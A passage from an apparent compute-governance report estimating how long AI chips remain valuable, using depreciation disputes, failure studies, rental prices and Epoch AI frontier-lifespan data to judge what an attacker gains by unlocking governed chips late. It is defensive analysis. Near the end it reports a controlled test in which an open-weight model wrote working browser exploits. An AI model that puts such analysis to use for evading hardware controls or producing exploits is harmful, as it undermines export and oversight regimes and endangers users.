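Morrow also complained about chips waiting in data centres that had no electricity supply yet. He said that $35 billion worth of them loses a billion dollars a month to depreciation, which implies a life of about three years. The loss of value may well be real, but companies wouldn't record it as depreciation, because they don't depreciate equipment until it is in service. The National Law Review notes that the biggest cloud companies had more than $100 billion of assets not yet in service. Similarly, a smuggler's locked chips lose value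 as they age in a warehouse, though a depreciation schedule may not have started.

### The replies

Nvidia answered Burry in a memo to analysts later in November 2025. According to the National Law Review, which relies on CNBC, Nvidia argued that customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and how much they are used. Nvidia also said that customers were still heavily using the A100, which was released in 2020.

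The first half of that reply is nearly circular, since Burry was disputing the schedules themselves. The A100 is better evidence, because if owners were still using it heavily after five years, a service life of two to three years is too short, at least for that generation. But heavy use does not prove that a chip still earns more than it costs to run, and Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its products last. Failure rates and rental prices are a better test than either side's opinion.

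Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a different reply at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. According to Rajgopal, he said that better software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Microsoft had reported some progress of this kind in July, saying it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot AI services since the start of the year by improving chips, systems and software together. It also said that demand exceeded its capacity, so it could sell the extra output quickly.

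Software improvements raise the amount of work an old chip can do, though they don't necessarily make it more competitive, because new chips benefit too. An attacker who needs three years to unlock a stock of chips will run them with software that is three years better, provided that developers still support that chip model. In that respect, the delay hurts the attacker less than the age of the hardware suggests.

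The most careful defence of the schedules is *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026), an article for investors on the website The Footnotes Analyst. Cooper is not persuaded that the lives are unreasonable. Accounting rules define useful life as the period over which a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can give different lives to the same chip without either being wrong. Managers also have a reason to be realistic, because if they choose too long a life, they will later have to raise the yearly charge or report a loss on equipment they retire early, and explain it to investors. Amazon recorded about $920 million in charges on equipment it had decided to retire early, around the time it shortened its server lives.

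That check works slowly, because an unrealistic six-year life may not cause trouble until a chip is three or four years old, and most AI equipment is newer. Depreciation in Amazon's cloud division rose from $2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs' figures. Probably more than half of the 2026 charge came from equipment less than two years old, so the companies have not had time to find out whether these chips will last six years.

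Cooper thinks the accounting rules are a bigger problem than the companies' honesty. International rules require a company to depreciate each part of a complicated asset over its own life if that part makes up a significant share of the cost, but US rules do not. The standard example is an aircraft, whose frame may have a different life from its other parts.

An invented example shows the effect on AI hardware. A company spends $300,000 on accelerators that will last four years and $100,000 on supporting equipment that will last twelve. Twelve years is plausible, since Amazon depreciates what it calls heavy equipment over ten to thirteen years, according to the extract from its accounts on edgar.tools. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years. If the company uses six years for everything, it charges about $67,000 a year. If it depreciates the parts separately, it charges about $83,000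 a year for the first four years, made up of $75,000 for the accelerators and $8,000 for the rest.

In this example, six years is a fair average for the equipment as a whole, although no accelerator lasts that long. Burry's claim about the chips and the accountants' figure for all the equipment could therefore both be right. Someone who took the published figure as the life of the chips would overestimate by two years how long an attacker has.

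### Which value matters to an attacker

Much of the dispute comes from people using "value" in different senses. Rajgopal separates several measures, four of which value the chip itself. *Historical cost* is what the owner paid, and book value is what remains of it after depreciation. *Value in use* is the present value of the cash the chip will help its owner earn. *Exit value* is what a buyer would pay today. *Replacement value* is the current cost of buying the same amount of useful work, which might mean buying a fraction of a newer chip.

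At three years old, the hypothetical $30,000 chip from the first section has $10,000 still to earn over the next four years. In this example, a used one sells for $7,000, and a new chip costs $40,000 and does five times the work.

| Measure | Value of the three-year-old chip | How to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Book value | $15,000 | $30,000 less three years of depreciation at $5,000 |
| Value in use | about $8,500 | Future earnings of $10,000, discounted at 10 percent a year |
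| Exit value | $7,000 | Price of a used chip |
| Replacement value | $8,000 | One fifth of the price of a new chip |

The book value is far above the others, and the gap may never show up in the accounts. Under US rules, a company has to write down equipment if the undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to bring in is less than the book value. This chip would fail the test on its own, because its expected cash flows are $10,000 and its book value is $15,000. But Rajgopal points out that companies usually apply the test to groups of assets. If newer chips and profitable software in the same group bring in enough cash, the old chip stays on the books at $15,000.

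An attacker cares mainly about the chips' value in use, meaning what they can do for the attacker once the break is ready. The purchase price is already spent whether or not the attack succeeds, so it should not affect the decision to attack, and book value matters even less.

The attacker's value in use may be very different from the original owner's. A chip that a cloud company retires to free up electricity for a newer one may stay useful for years to an attacker who has spare power and cannot buy the newer one. Value in use is also hard for outsiders to estimate, even at a public company. Rajgopal notes that it depends on managers' forecasts, and that chips earn money jointly with software, data and engineers. A regulator estimating it for a secret military programme has even less information.

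Breaking a chip is worth no more than it would cost to get the same computing another way. If an attacker could get it abroad for $6,000 per chip, spending $8,000 per chip to unlock old hardware would be foolish, even if each unlocked chip would earn $8,500. Restricting chip sales removes the cheap alternatives, which makes this limit much higher and a late break more valuable. A buyer under an export ban has to pay the smuggler's price, and governed chips sold by smugglers may be locked too.

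Exit value matters to a trader who wants to unlock chips and sell them. The trader's gain per chip is the price of an unlocked chip minus the price of a locked one and the cost of unlocking it. Used prices for ordinary chips give only the unlocked price.

### What a schedule can contribute to the estimate

An accounting life is an audited estimate of how long, on average, the owner expects to use a mix of equipment. A company that expected to scrap most of its servers after two years would have trouble defending a six-year schedule to its auditors. The five-to-six-year figures are therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how long large cloud companies plan to keep equipment running, but not how long a smuggler or a state would.

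Outsiders will find it hard to separate AI chips from the other equipment in company accounts. According to the extract on edgar.tools (2026), Alphabet had $266 billion of property and equipment in service at the end of 2025, and about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure consisted of servers and network equipment. That percentage does not separate AI accelerators from ordinary servers. CoreWeave's six-year depreciation period may be more informative, since its main business is renting out AI chips, but the company is young and has owned few chips for that long.

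How much the dispute matters depends on how long the attack takes to develop. Suppose the owner installs a chip on the day of its release and the attacker starts work the same day. If development takes two years, as in the middle case from the previous section, a six-year life leaves four years of expected use after the break, while Burry's two to three years leave at most one. An attack that takes six months to develop leaves most of the chip's life on either estimate. One that takes five years leaves one year if the chip lasts six, and none on Burry's estimate.

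Even a correct accounting life would not give the remaining value share. Straight-line depreciation assumes that each year of use is worth the same, and the National Law Review points out that companies use it by convention. The rules also allow methods that charge more in the early years. The invented chip earns money for seven years, longer than any life in the table of companies, but it earns three quarters of its total in the first three:

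| Age of the chip when the break is ready | Book value left, six-year life | Book value left, three-year life | Remaining value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| 2 years | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| 3 years | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 4 years | 33% | 0% | 13% |
| 5 years | 17% | 0% | 5% |

A defender who used the six-year schedule would think that a break after three years captured half of the chip's value, twice the true share. With the three-year schedule, the defender would conclude that the attacker got nothing, and might leave $10,000 per chip unprotected. Filling in the right column requires knowing what a chip earns at each age, which no depreciation schedule includes.

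## Measuring how long chips run and what they earn as they age

Estimating what a chip earns at each age requires knowing the share of chips that still work at that age and the hourly price of using one. There is less data on failures than on prices, and the most quoted failure figure does not count dead chips.

### Interruptions and replacements

The 9 percent annual failure rate reported in AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the training job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the GPUs' processors. AFP counted those 220 stops as failures, which comes to about nine per hundred chips per year.

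But a chip that interrupts a job is not necessarily dead. Chris Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted interrupted jobs rather than the cards it replaced. Meta's chips worked in step, so a fault in one could stop them all, and the same bad chip could stop the job more than once. Many faults clear after a reset. Meta's software handled nearly all the stops, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times.

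*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) counts the chips that operators replaced in Delta, a computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. They replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days because the chips would no longer start, and two of 608 H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. From these counts, Zeoli calculates annual replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100. Delta's A100s produced 14,821 critical errors over the same 895 days, or about 3,700 for each A100 replaced.

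Because there were only six replacements, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.1 to 0.9 percent a year for the A100 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100. Delta's A100s were also busy only about half the time. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*, compared Delta with two other supercomputers that use A100s and found it the most reliable of the three. Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory, had about 2,500 times Delta's rate of uncorrectable memory errors. Still, fewer than 0.53 percent of the GPUs on each machine had such an error, so a few bad chips caused nearly all of them.

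The largest record comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports 295 double-bit errors on 112 of these GPUs, or 0.4 percent. In a double-bit error, two bits of the same memory word flip, and the hardware can detect the damage but not repair it. Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of the 33 GPUs that had the error more than once. Zeoli also gives 0.4 percent, but for five and a half years of operation, whereas the study covers less than two and a half, from January 2020 to May 2022. The percentage also leaves out chips that failed in other ways.

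The monthly number of double-bit errors on Summit did not rise during the study, so there was no sign of the chips wearing out together. However, chips that had been used more heavily over their lives were more likely to have errors. Oles and colleagues compare this lifetime use to the mileage on a car. By that logic, chips locked in a warehouse for three years should be in better condition than chips of the same age from a busy data centre.

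Oak Ridge's earlier supercomputer, Titan, had a worse record. According to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), its 18,688 GPUs went through three rounds of repairs in just under seven years, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. A single design weakness can therefore affect thousands of chips. Oak Ridge could arrange repairs on that scale, but a smuggler could not ask the manufacturer for help.

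If failure rates stayed constant, 97 percent of chips would still work after eight years at Delta's A100 rate. At 3 percent a year, the top of the H100 range, 78 percent would. Even if 9 percent of chips really did fail permanently each year, 47 percent would still work. Rates may rise with age, and neither the Delta study nor the Summit study followed chips for eight years. But unless rates rise steeply, failures will not remove most of an attacker's stock before a break is ready.

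### The claim that chips last one to three years

In August 2026, BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* still repeated a much shorter figure, that heavily used data-centre GPUs last one to three years. BGR took the figure from an X post by the investor Tech Fund that Tom's Hardware had reported earlier. Tech Fund quoted someone described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet, who supposedly said that a GPU in use 60 to 70 percent of the time would survive one or two years, or three at most. Tom's Hardware could not verify the person's name.

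The claim therefore rests on one anonymous remark, and it fits the replacement data badly. If half of all chips failed within two years, Delta would have lost more than 200 of its 448 A100s in 895 days, but it replaced four. Delta's chips were somewhat less busy than the ones in the quotation, though that can hardly explain a fiftyfold difference.

It also conflicts with what Alphabet has said publicly. Zeoli reports that the company's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilisation, and Fortune (2025) quotes analysts making the same point. This shows that some chips last that long but not how many do, because Google could have scrapped half of the original stock and still be keeping every remaining chip busy.

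### When owners retire old chips

Cloud companies announce when they will stop renting out a type of chip, so service life is easier to observe than failure. Age in the table is the time since the chip's release.

| Chip | Released | Cloud company and retirement date | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, by 2024 | Up to 10 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google Cloud, September 2026 | About 10 years |
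| V100 | 2017 | Microsoft Azure, September 2025 | About 8 years |

Zeoli gives slightly lower ages for the two older chips, about seven years for the K80 and nine for the P100, probably because the clouds began renting them out some time after release. Trail of Bits, a security company, wrote in *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) that Google Cloud and Azure had dropped ten-year-old server GPUs but Amazon had not. Some chips may stay in service even longer. Cape Fear Advisors found in *The Second Contract* (2026) that the price lists of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle went back to chips from 2014 and 2016.

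These ages exceed the five or six years that cloud companies use in their accounts. But a retirement date is when a company stopped renting out the last chips of a generation, and it may have removed most of that generation years earlier. It may also have bought some of those last chips well after the release date, which would make them younger than the table suggests.

Supercomputers are better for this purpose because all their chips start work at about the same time. Oak Ridge planned to shut Summit down at the end of 2023 but kept it for another year because researchers were still getting so much out of it. The lab set the final date at 15 November 2024, after almost six years of production service (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). In the last month, only about 0.5 percent of its nodes were idle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Summit supercomputer gets virtual farewell on Zoom*.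 The extra year required a new storage system because the old one was failing (Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, 2024). An attacker who wants to run old chips for years will also have to maintain the storage, networks and cooling around them.

Owners often retire working chips because they have a better use for the money or the space. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer could have kept running, but the lab got more from spending on newer hardware. An attacker who cannot buy newer hardware does not have that reason to retire old chips.

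The end of software support matters more to that attacker. Programs run on Nvidia's chips through a software platform called CUDA. According to Zeoli, CUDA 13.0 stopped supporting the V100's chip family in August 2025, eight years after the V100's release. A V100 still works with earlier versions, but its owner gets no further improvements and may have to adapt new programs to run on it.

An attacker may have to give up updates much sooner, because an update could undo the break, as Nvidia's later driver did with the mining limiter. The attacker's software then stops improving on the day of the break, unless the attacker can write or adapt the improvements independently. A state could pay engineers to do that for 100,000 chips, but a small company renting out a few hundred would probably find it too expensive.

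Finding spare chips is a smaller problem. An attacker with 100,000 chips would lose about 800 a year at Delta's H100 failure rate, or about 3,000 at an annual rate of 3 percent. The attacker could salvage parts from the dead chips and use the workshops that already repair banned chips in China. But if the break requires physical work on each chip, every replacement will need that work too.

### What an hour on an old chip sells for

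The A100 has the longest useful price history. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour to rent one in its cloud in 2020, and by September 2026 the going rate was $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the decline at 18 percent a year, which corresponds to a current price of about $1.25. The decline is 21 percent a year if the current price is $1.02, and 15 percent if it is $1.58.

These figures may overstate the decline, since they compare a large cloud company's list price with a market price that probably includes cheaper sellers. The decline also has not been steady. Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, put the A100 at $1.35 in December 2025, which is within the range for September 2026, so the decline may have stopped during those nine months.

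The H100's price fell much faster and then recovered:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental price near the peak |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data's rental figure |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

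The December figure comes from Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* and the others from Zeoli. A spot price is what a customer pays without a long commitment. It is usually higher than the contract price, so the two are not directly comparable. One-year contract prices rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026. By then, sellers had run out of H100s to rent on demand, and CoreWeave reported that A100 prices were also rising.

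The recovery continued into October 2026, when HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026) cited a Silicon Data report that used A100s and H100s were holding their value better than expected. The newer B200 was selling for 158 percent of its original price. Elon Musk said that short-term rents were still rising, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a GPU lasts at least eight years.

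Huang's remark is weak evidence, because he adjusts his opinion of old chips to what Nvidia is selling. In March 2025, when Nvidia wanted customers to move from the H100's family, Hopper, to its successor, Blackwell, AFP quoted him as saying there were circumstances in which Hopper was fine, but "Not many". Contracts are better evidence, because they commit the customer to paying for a chip's hours whatever newer chips can do by then. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

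One reason for the demand is that inference, which means running a finished model, is less demanding than training. The analysts Fortune quotes argue that the latest hardware helps with inference but often isn't essential, because a larger number of older chips can do the same work. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) adds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older chips useful. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one, which gives customers a reason to rent hardware and run the model themselves. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some interest in an active market for old chips.

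An attacker could use unlocked chips for the same work, but there is a limit to how much rent an old chip can earn. Cape Fear Advisors notes that a customer able to build its own data centres will not pay more for an hour of computing than it would cost to produce that hour itself. Newer chips lower that cost, and therefore the rent on older ones, unless the newer chips are hard to get.

### When rent falls to running cost

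A chip's economic life ends when an hour on it sells for no more than the hour costs to provide:

Rent = running cost

If rent falls by the same percentage every year, the time until then is:

Economic life = ln(starting rent ÷ running cost) ÷ −ln(1 − yearly decline)

Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run. Electricity accounts for only $0.05 of that, and nearly all the rest is colocation, the fee for space, cooling and a power connection in someone else's data centre. If rent starts at $4.10 an hour and falls 18 percent a year, it drops to the running cost after ln(10.25) / −ln(0.82) = 2.33 / 0.198 = 11.7 years. With that economic life, the A100 would keep earning money until early 2032.

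That is longer than any retirement age in the table above, and about the age of the oldest chips still on the price lists. It's also an extrapolation from six years of prices, and it changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Economic life of an A100 |
|---|---|
| Rent falls 18 percent a year, running cost $0.40 | 11.7 years |
| Rent falls 15 percent a year | 14.3 years |
| Rent falls 21 percent a year | 9.9 years |
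| Running cost is $0.80 | 8.2 years |
| Owner pays $0.40 every hour but rents the chip out for only 70 percent of hours | 9.9 years |

The last row matters because colocation fees are due whether or not anyone is renting the chip. At 70 percent utilisation, Zeoli's assumption for the H100, each rented hour has to cover $0.57 of cost.

For the H100, the estimate depends heavily on the date it is made. Suppose the chip rented for $8 an hour in July 2023 and also costs $0.40 an hour to run, which is probably low, since it can draw 700 watts against the A100's 400. By December 2025 its rent was $2.10, an average decline of 42 percent a year, which gives an economic life of 5.5 years. By September 2026 the rent had risen to $2.75, which reduces the average decline since July 2023 to 28 percent a year and lengthens the estimated life to 9 years.

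A regulator should therefore not treat a curve fitted to one chip's latest price as a property of the hardware. The A100's 18 percent also comes from only one chip, but it is a safer starting point because it averages over six years that included both shortage and oversupply.

A chip with a long economic life can still earn little in its later years. At a rent of $1.25 an hour, an A100 earns $0.85 after running costs, compared with $3.70 at launch. If rent falls 18 percent a year, it would be between $0.56 and $0.69 in the chip's tenth year, leaving at most $0.29 after running costs. An attacker who unlocks an A100 at that age gets a machine that makes only a small profit.

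### How scarce power shortens economic life

The formula assumes that the old chip has a place in a data centre that nothing better could use. But if the owner cannot get more electricity, every old chip draws power that a newer one could use to do more work.

Goedecke roughly estimates that Nvidia's B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 but does five times as much work, so one B100 could run on the power used by two A100s. At $1.25 an hour each, the two A100s bring in $2.50 an hour, or $1.70 after $0.80 in running costs. If customers pay the same for each unit of work, the B100 brings in $6.25 an hour and has the same running costs. If it costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, and the owner rents it out 70 percent of the time for five years, the purchase adds about $1.30 to the cost of each rented hour. That leaves $4.15 an hour, more than twice what the two A100s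 earn.

The owner should therefore replace the A100s even though each brings in three times its running cost. On these assumptions, replacement is profitable whenever an A100's rent is above about $0.43. The A100's economic life at this site would then be roughly five years from its release rather than 12, ending as soon as the owner can get B100s in quantity.

Yet A100s were still earning money in 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives power constraints as one of the reasons. Limited power gives an owner who can buy newer chips a reason to remove old ones, but it also limits how many new chips can be switched on across the market, which raises the rent for every chip that already has a power connection.

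Replacement is also slower in practice than in the example. Cape Fear Advisors points out that owners rarely dismantle or move an installed rack of chips. When a customer's contract ends, any income above running cost is better than switching the rack off. CoreWeave's lenders also forbid the company to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Some older buildings may lack the power and cooling that the newest chips need, which would explain why Tom's Hardware also mentions legacy infrastructure.

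The simple formula is the better guide for an attacker who cannot buy newer chips, because the only alternative to an old chip is no chip. If a cloud company short of power sells its governed chips after five years with their mechanisms intact, an attacker who can break those mechanisms could buy the chips cheaply.

### Whether the market can absorb old chips

Nvidia has said that owners can move old chips from training to inference and then to other scientific and business computing. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepted this logic in a December 2025 response but argued that the resale market would be too small to support chip lives of five or six years.

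His first objection was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had passed $115 billion a year, while the buyers of used chips made up only a fraction of that market. Most businesses rent AI services and don't need their own chips. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, so the likely buyers are largely the same companies trying to sell.

The second was that Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and owners have to sell their used chips before the next one arrives. He compared this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30 percent of their value a year. Nvidia can have the same effect without cutting prices, because a new chip that does more work for the same money makes the old one worth less. He also made the argument about power, citing a Silicon Data index on which Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient.

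Finally, Kshirsagar pointed to H100 rental prices, which had fallen by about 70 percent from their peak. He concluded that prices for both the H100 and the A100 had "collapsed to their OpEx + a small margin", meaning little more than running cost. AFP reports that he put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years. In the same article, the analyst Gil Luria estimated that a chip three or four years old would sell for 10 to 15 percent of its value when new.

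Even at the time, the rents supported Kshirsagar's conclusion less than they seemed to. He gives no figure for running cost, and at Zeoli's figure of $0.40, an A100 renting for $1.35 earned more than three times what it cost to run. Kshirsagar's conclusion would hold only if the true cost were closer to a dollar. Some owners may well pay that much once they include staff, repairs and idle time, but he does not show that they do.

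Demand for computing then grew faster than Kshirsagar expected, and the new chips did not push the old ones out of use. The September 2026 spot price for the H100 was 31 percent above the figure he quoted. A customer was willing to sign a contract until 2029 for the A100, which was already more than five years old when he wrote. The H100 still rented for about a third of its 2023 peak in September 2026, although Luria was talking about resale values, which can move differently from rents.

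His mechanism may still work, because the recovery shows only that supply did not outrun demand in 2026. Used prices had already dropped sharply once. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, when new ones cost $25,000 to $40,000, and that their prices then fell steeply as supply improved. Lenders are also cautious. According to Zeoli, GPU-backed loans usually run for three to five years and end before the customer's contract does.

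Suppose a new glut cut all rents in half. An A100 that rents for $1.25 an hour would drop to about $0.63, still above its running cost, but its hourly profit would fall by 74 percent, from $0.85 to $0.22. If rents then kept falling at 18 percent a year, the chip would have 2.2 years of economic life left instead of 5.7. At that rate of decline, a lasting halving of rents shortens any chip's economic life by three and a half years, if it has that much left.

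In a glut, the oldest chips would lose the largest share of their profit, because running costs already take up more of their rent. A slow attacker ends up with these older chips, so a glut would do more harm to an attacker who planned to rent out unlocked chips after four or five years than to one who was ready after a single year. It would also make legal computing cheaper, which would lower the most that anyone should pay to break a chip.

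An attacker cut off from the legal market would be less affected. Fortune's analysts describe Chinese demand for AI chips as "insatiable" and expect the black market to keep making up part of the shortage. A glut in the United States might lower smugglers' prices somewhat, but export controls would still keep most of the surplus out of China. The rents in the tables above therefore probably understate what an unlocked chip is worth to such an attacker.

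## Judging when a chip generation stops mattering for frontier AI

An attacker can profit from renting out unlocked chips for as long as customers pay more than the chips cost to run. The chips stop being useful for training frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) sooner, because other developers use more computing power every year. A chip can therefore become too weak for frontier training even if it works as well as it did when new.

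Running existing models is less demanding. The attacker needs enough chips to hold the model and generate answers at a tolerable speed, and developers keep releasing better models to run.

| What the attacker wants to do | What ends it | Time from the chip's release |
|---|---|---|
| Train one of the ten largest models | Other developers' training runs outgrow the attacker's chips | 2.3 to 4.5 years for recent designs |
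| Rent out the chips | Rent falls to running cost | About 8 to 14 years for an A100 |
| Run existing models | The chips fail, or new models no longer run on them | No fixed limit; Nvidia's software dropped the V100 after 8 years |

### Epoch AI's study of frontier lifespans

The figures for training are frontier lifespans, which Epoch AI measured by combining its AI model data with its chip data. It counted a model as frontier if its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, was among the ten largest when the model came out. It left out consumer graphics cards and found 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

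The five designs from the V100 onwards had a median of 3.9 years, compared with 2.6 years for seven older designs, which ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 years. Epoch considers the newer group the better guide because developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each of its designs, compared with 2.1 on each older design.

Those two groups contain only 12 of the 14 designs because Epoch excluded any design with a frontier model published in the last seven months. Developers might use such a design again. Epoch chose seven months because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same recent design were that long or shorter. A design that has gone longer without a new frontier model is therefore probably finished, but Epoch may have counted some designs as finished too early.

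Leaving out chips still in use can bias the result downward, because it excludes a design that developers are still using after five years while including one they dropped after two. The effect on the median is limited. If both missing designs are recent and outlast 3.9 years, the median for all seven will be between 3.9 and 4.5 years. If developers soon drop both, the median will fall.

Other weaknesses in the data are harder to correct. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes lifespans look slightly longer than they were. Epoch also says that it identified the chips for only 64 of 88 frontier models, and that nine of the unknown cases could affect the result. It does not reconcile that total of 88 with the 149. Because there are only five recent designs, a range of 3.5 to 4.5 years is a safer input than 3.9. Nvidia first sold the H100 in the third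 quarter of 2022, so that range would end its frontier lifespan between early 2026 and early 2027.

Epoch repeated the analysis for all models it considers notable, whatever their size. The median for nine recent designs was only 2.1 years, mainly because this group includes chips that few developers ever used. But developers were still training notable models on one design 6.5 years after its release. An attacker with modest aims can therefore use a chip well after developers stop training frontier models on it.

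Most owners also buy their chips well after a design's release. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory) by the end of 2024, about 75% of them that year. If an attacker had started work on the H100 at its release and taken two years, the break would have been ready in the quarter of 2024 with the highest sales. The most recently sold chips would still have had about two years of frontier use ahead of them.

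### How fast a fixed fleet falls behind

Most developers in Epoch's study could buy newer chips when they wanted them. An attacker may be stuck with a fixed fleet, a stock of chips that does not grow. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the fleet's share of it after T years is:

Share after T years = starting share ÷ g^T

According to Epoch AI's latest figure, from October 2026, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent chips make up most of it. With g = 2.5, three years of growth multiply the stock by 2.5³ = 15.6, so the fleet keeps 6.4 percent of its original share.

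The stock itself has recently grown somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and expects similar growth in 2026. That total includes chips that were not yet running and chips that had been retired, although Epoch AI thinks the retired chips make little difference.

| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Share left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
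|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

A fleet of 100,000 H100s was 0.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the same fleet will be 0.03 percent of it at the end of 2028.

The fleet falls behind the leading companies even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A rival with 100,000 H100s would have matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 but would have had about 6 percent of its computing power two years later.

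The rate also depends on the kind of work. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity for agents kept growing at that rate for three years, a fixed fleet's share of it would fall to about 1 percent of its starting value. That projection rests on only one year of data, but the data suggests that measuring raw computing power overstates how useful old chips remain.

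An attacker trying to keep up with frontier AI by using more old chips would need several times as many each year. Suppose a leading developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. At that rate, a leading model three years later would take 64 to 125 times as much compute, or 6.4 to 12.5 million H100s for 90 days.

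The attacker could train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about 8.6 months make little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer does better to start later. Even a run of that length would need 2.2 to 4.3 million H100s. Nvidia had sold only 3.6 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2024, so a smuggler is unlikely to collect enough.

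### What an old fleet can still train

Although the fleet's share shrinks, what it can do grows, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that these improvements cut the requirement about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. If a is that factor:

Compute needed after T years = original compute ÷ a^T

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre in the world, Colossus 1 in Memphis, held 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, the fleet would do about 3 × 10^26 operations in the same 90-day run, enough to train a leading model at the time.

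Suppose an attacker buys an identical fleet that month and needs three years to unlock it. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a model of the same quality falls by a factor of 27 by September 2027, to about 10^25 operations. The attacker's old chips can do that in a little over three days. The job takes 11 days if methods improve only twofold a year, and 10 hours if they improve sixfold.

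If the attacker trains for the full 90 days instead, the resulting model is as good as one that would have needed 27 times as much compute in 2024. But the leading developers also have the better methods, and they have 64 to 125 times as much compute. The attacker's model is therefore far behind the frontier of 2027, even though it is far better than the best model of 2024.

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the new methods, but companies keep many of them secret. An attacker whose methods are a year out of date would get only a ninefold improvement, so the job would take 10 days instead of three. Ten days is still very little time for an owner who has already waited three years.

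Small fleets may gain less than the calculation implies. By that calculation, 3,700 of the old H100s could match the 2024 model in 90 days. But Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. In one of his examples, with invented numbers, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. The estimate is therefore more reliable for an attacker with tens of thousands of chips than for one with a few hundred.

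### Running models that others have trained

Many attackers don't need to train anything, because they can download open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap for hacking and other cyber tasks at six to seven months in October 2026. If companies keep releasing such models, an attacker who unlocks three-year-old chips in 2029 could run models less than a year behind the frontier.

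Some of those models will be too large to run well on old chips. But Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly, so an owner of old chips may be able to use one of those instead.

These models can already do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

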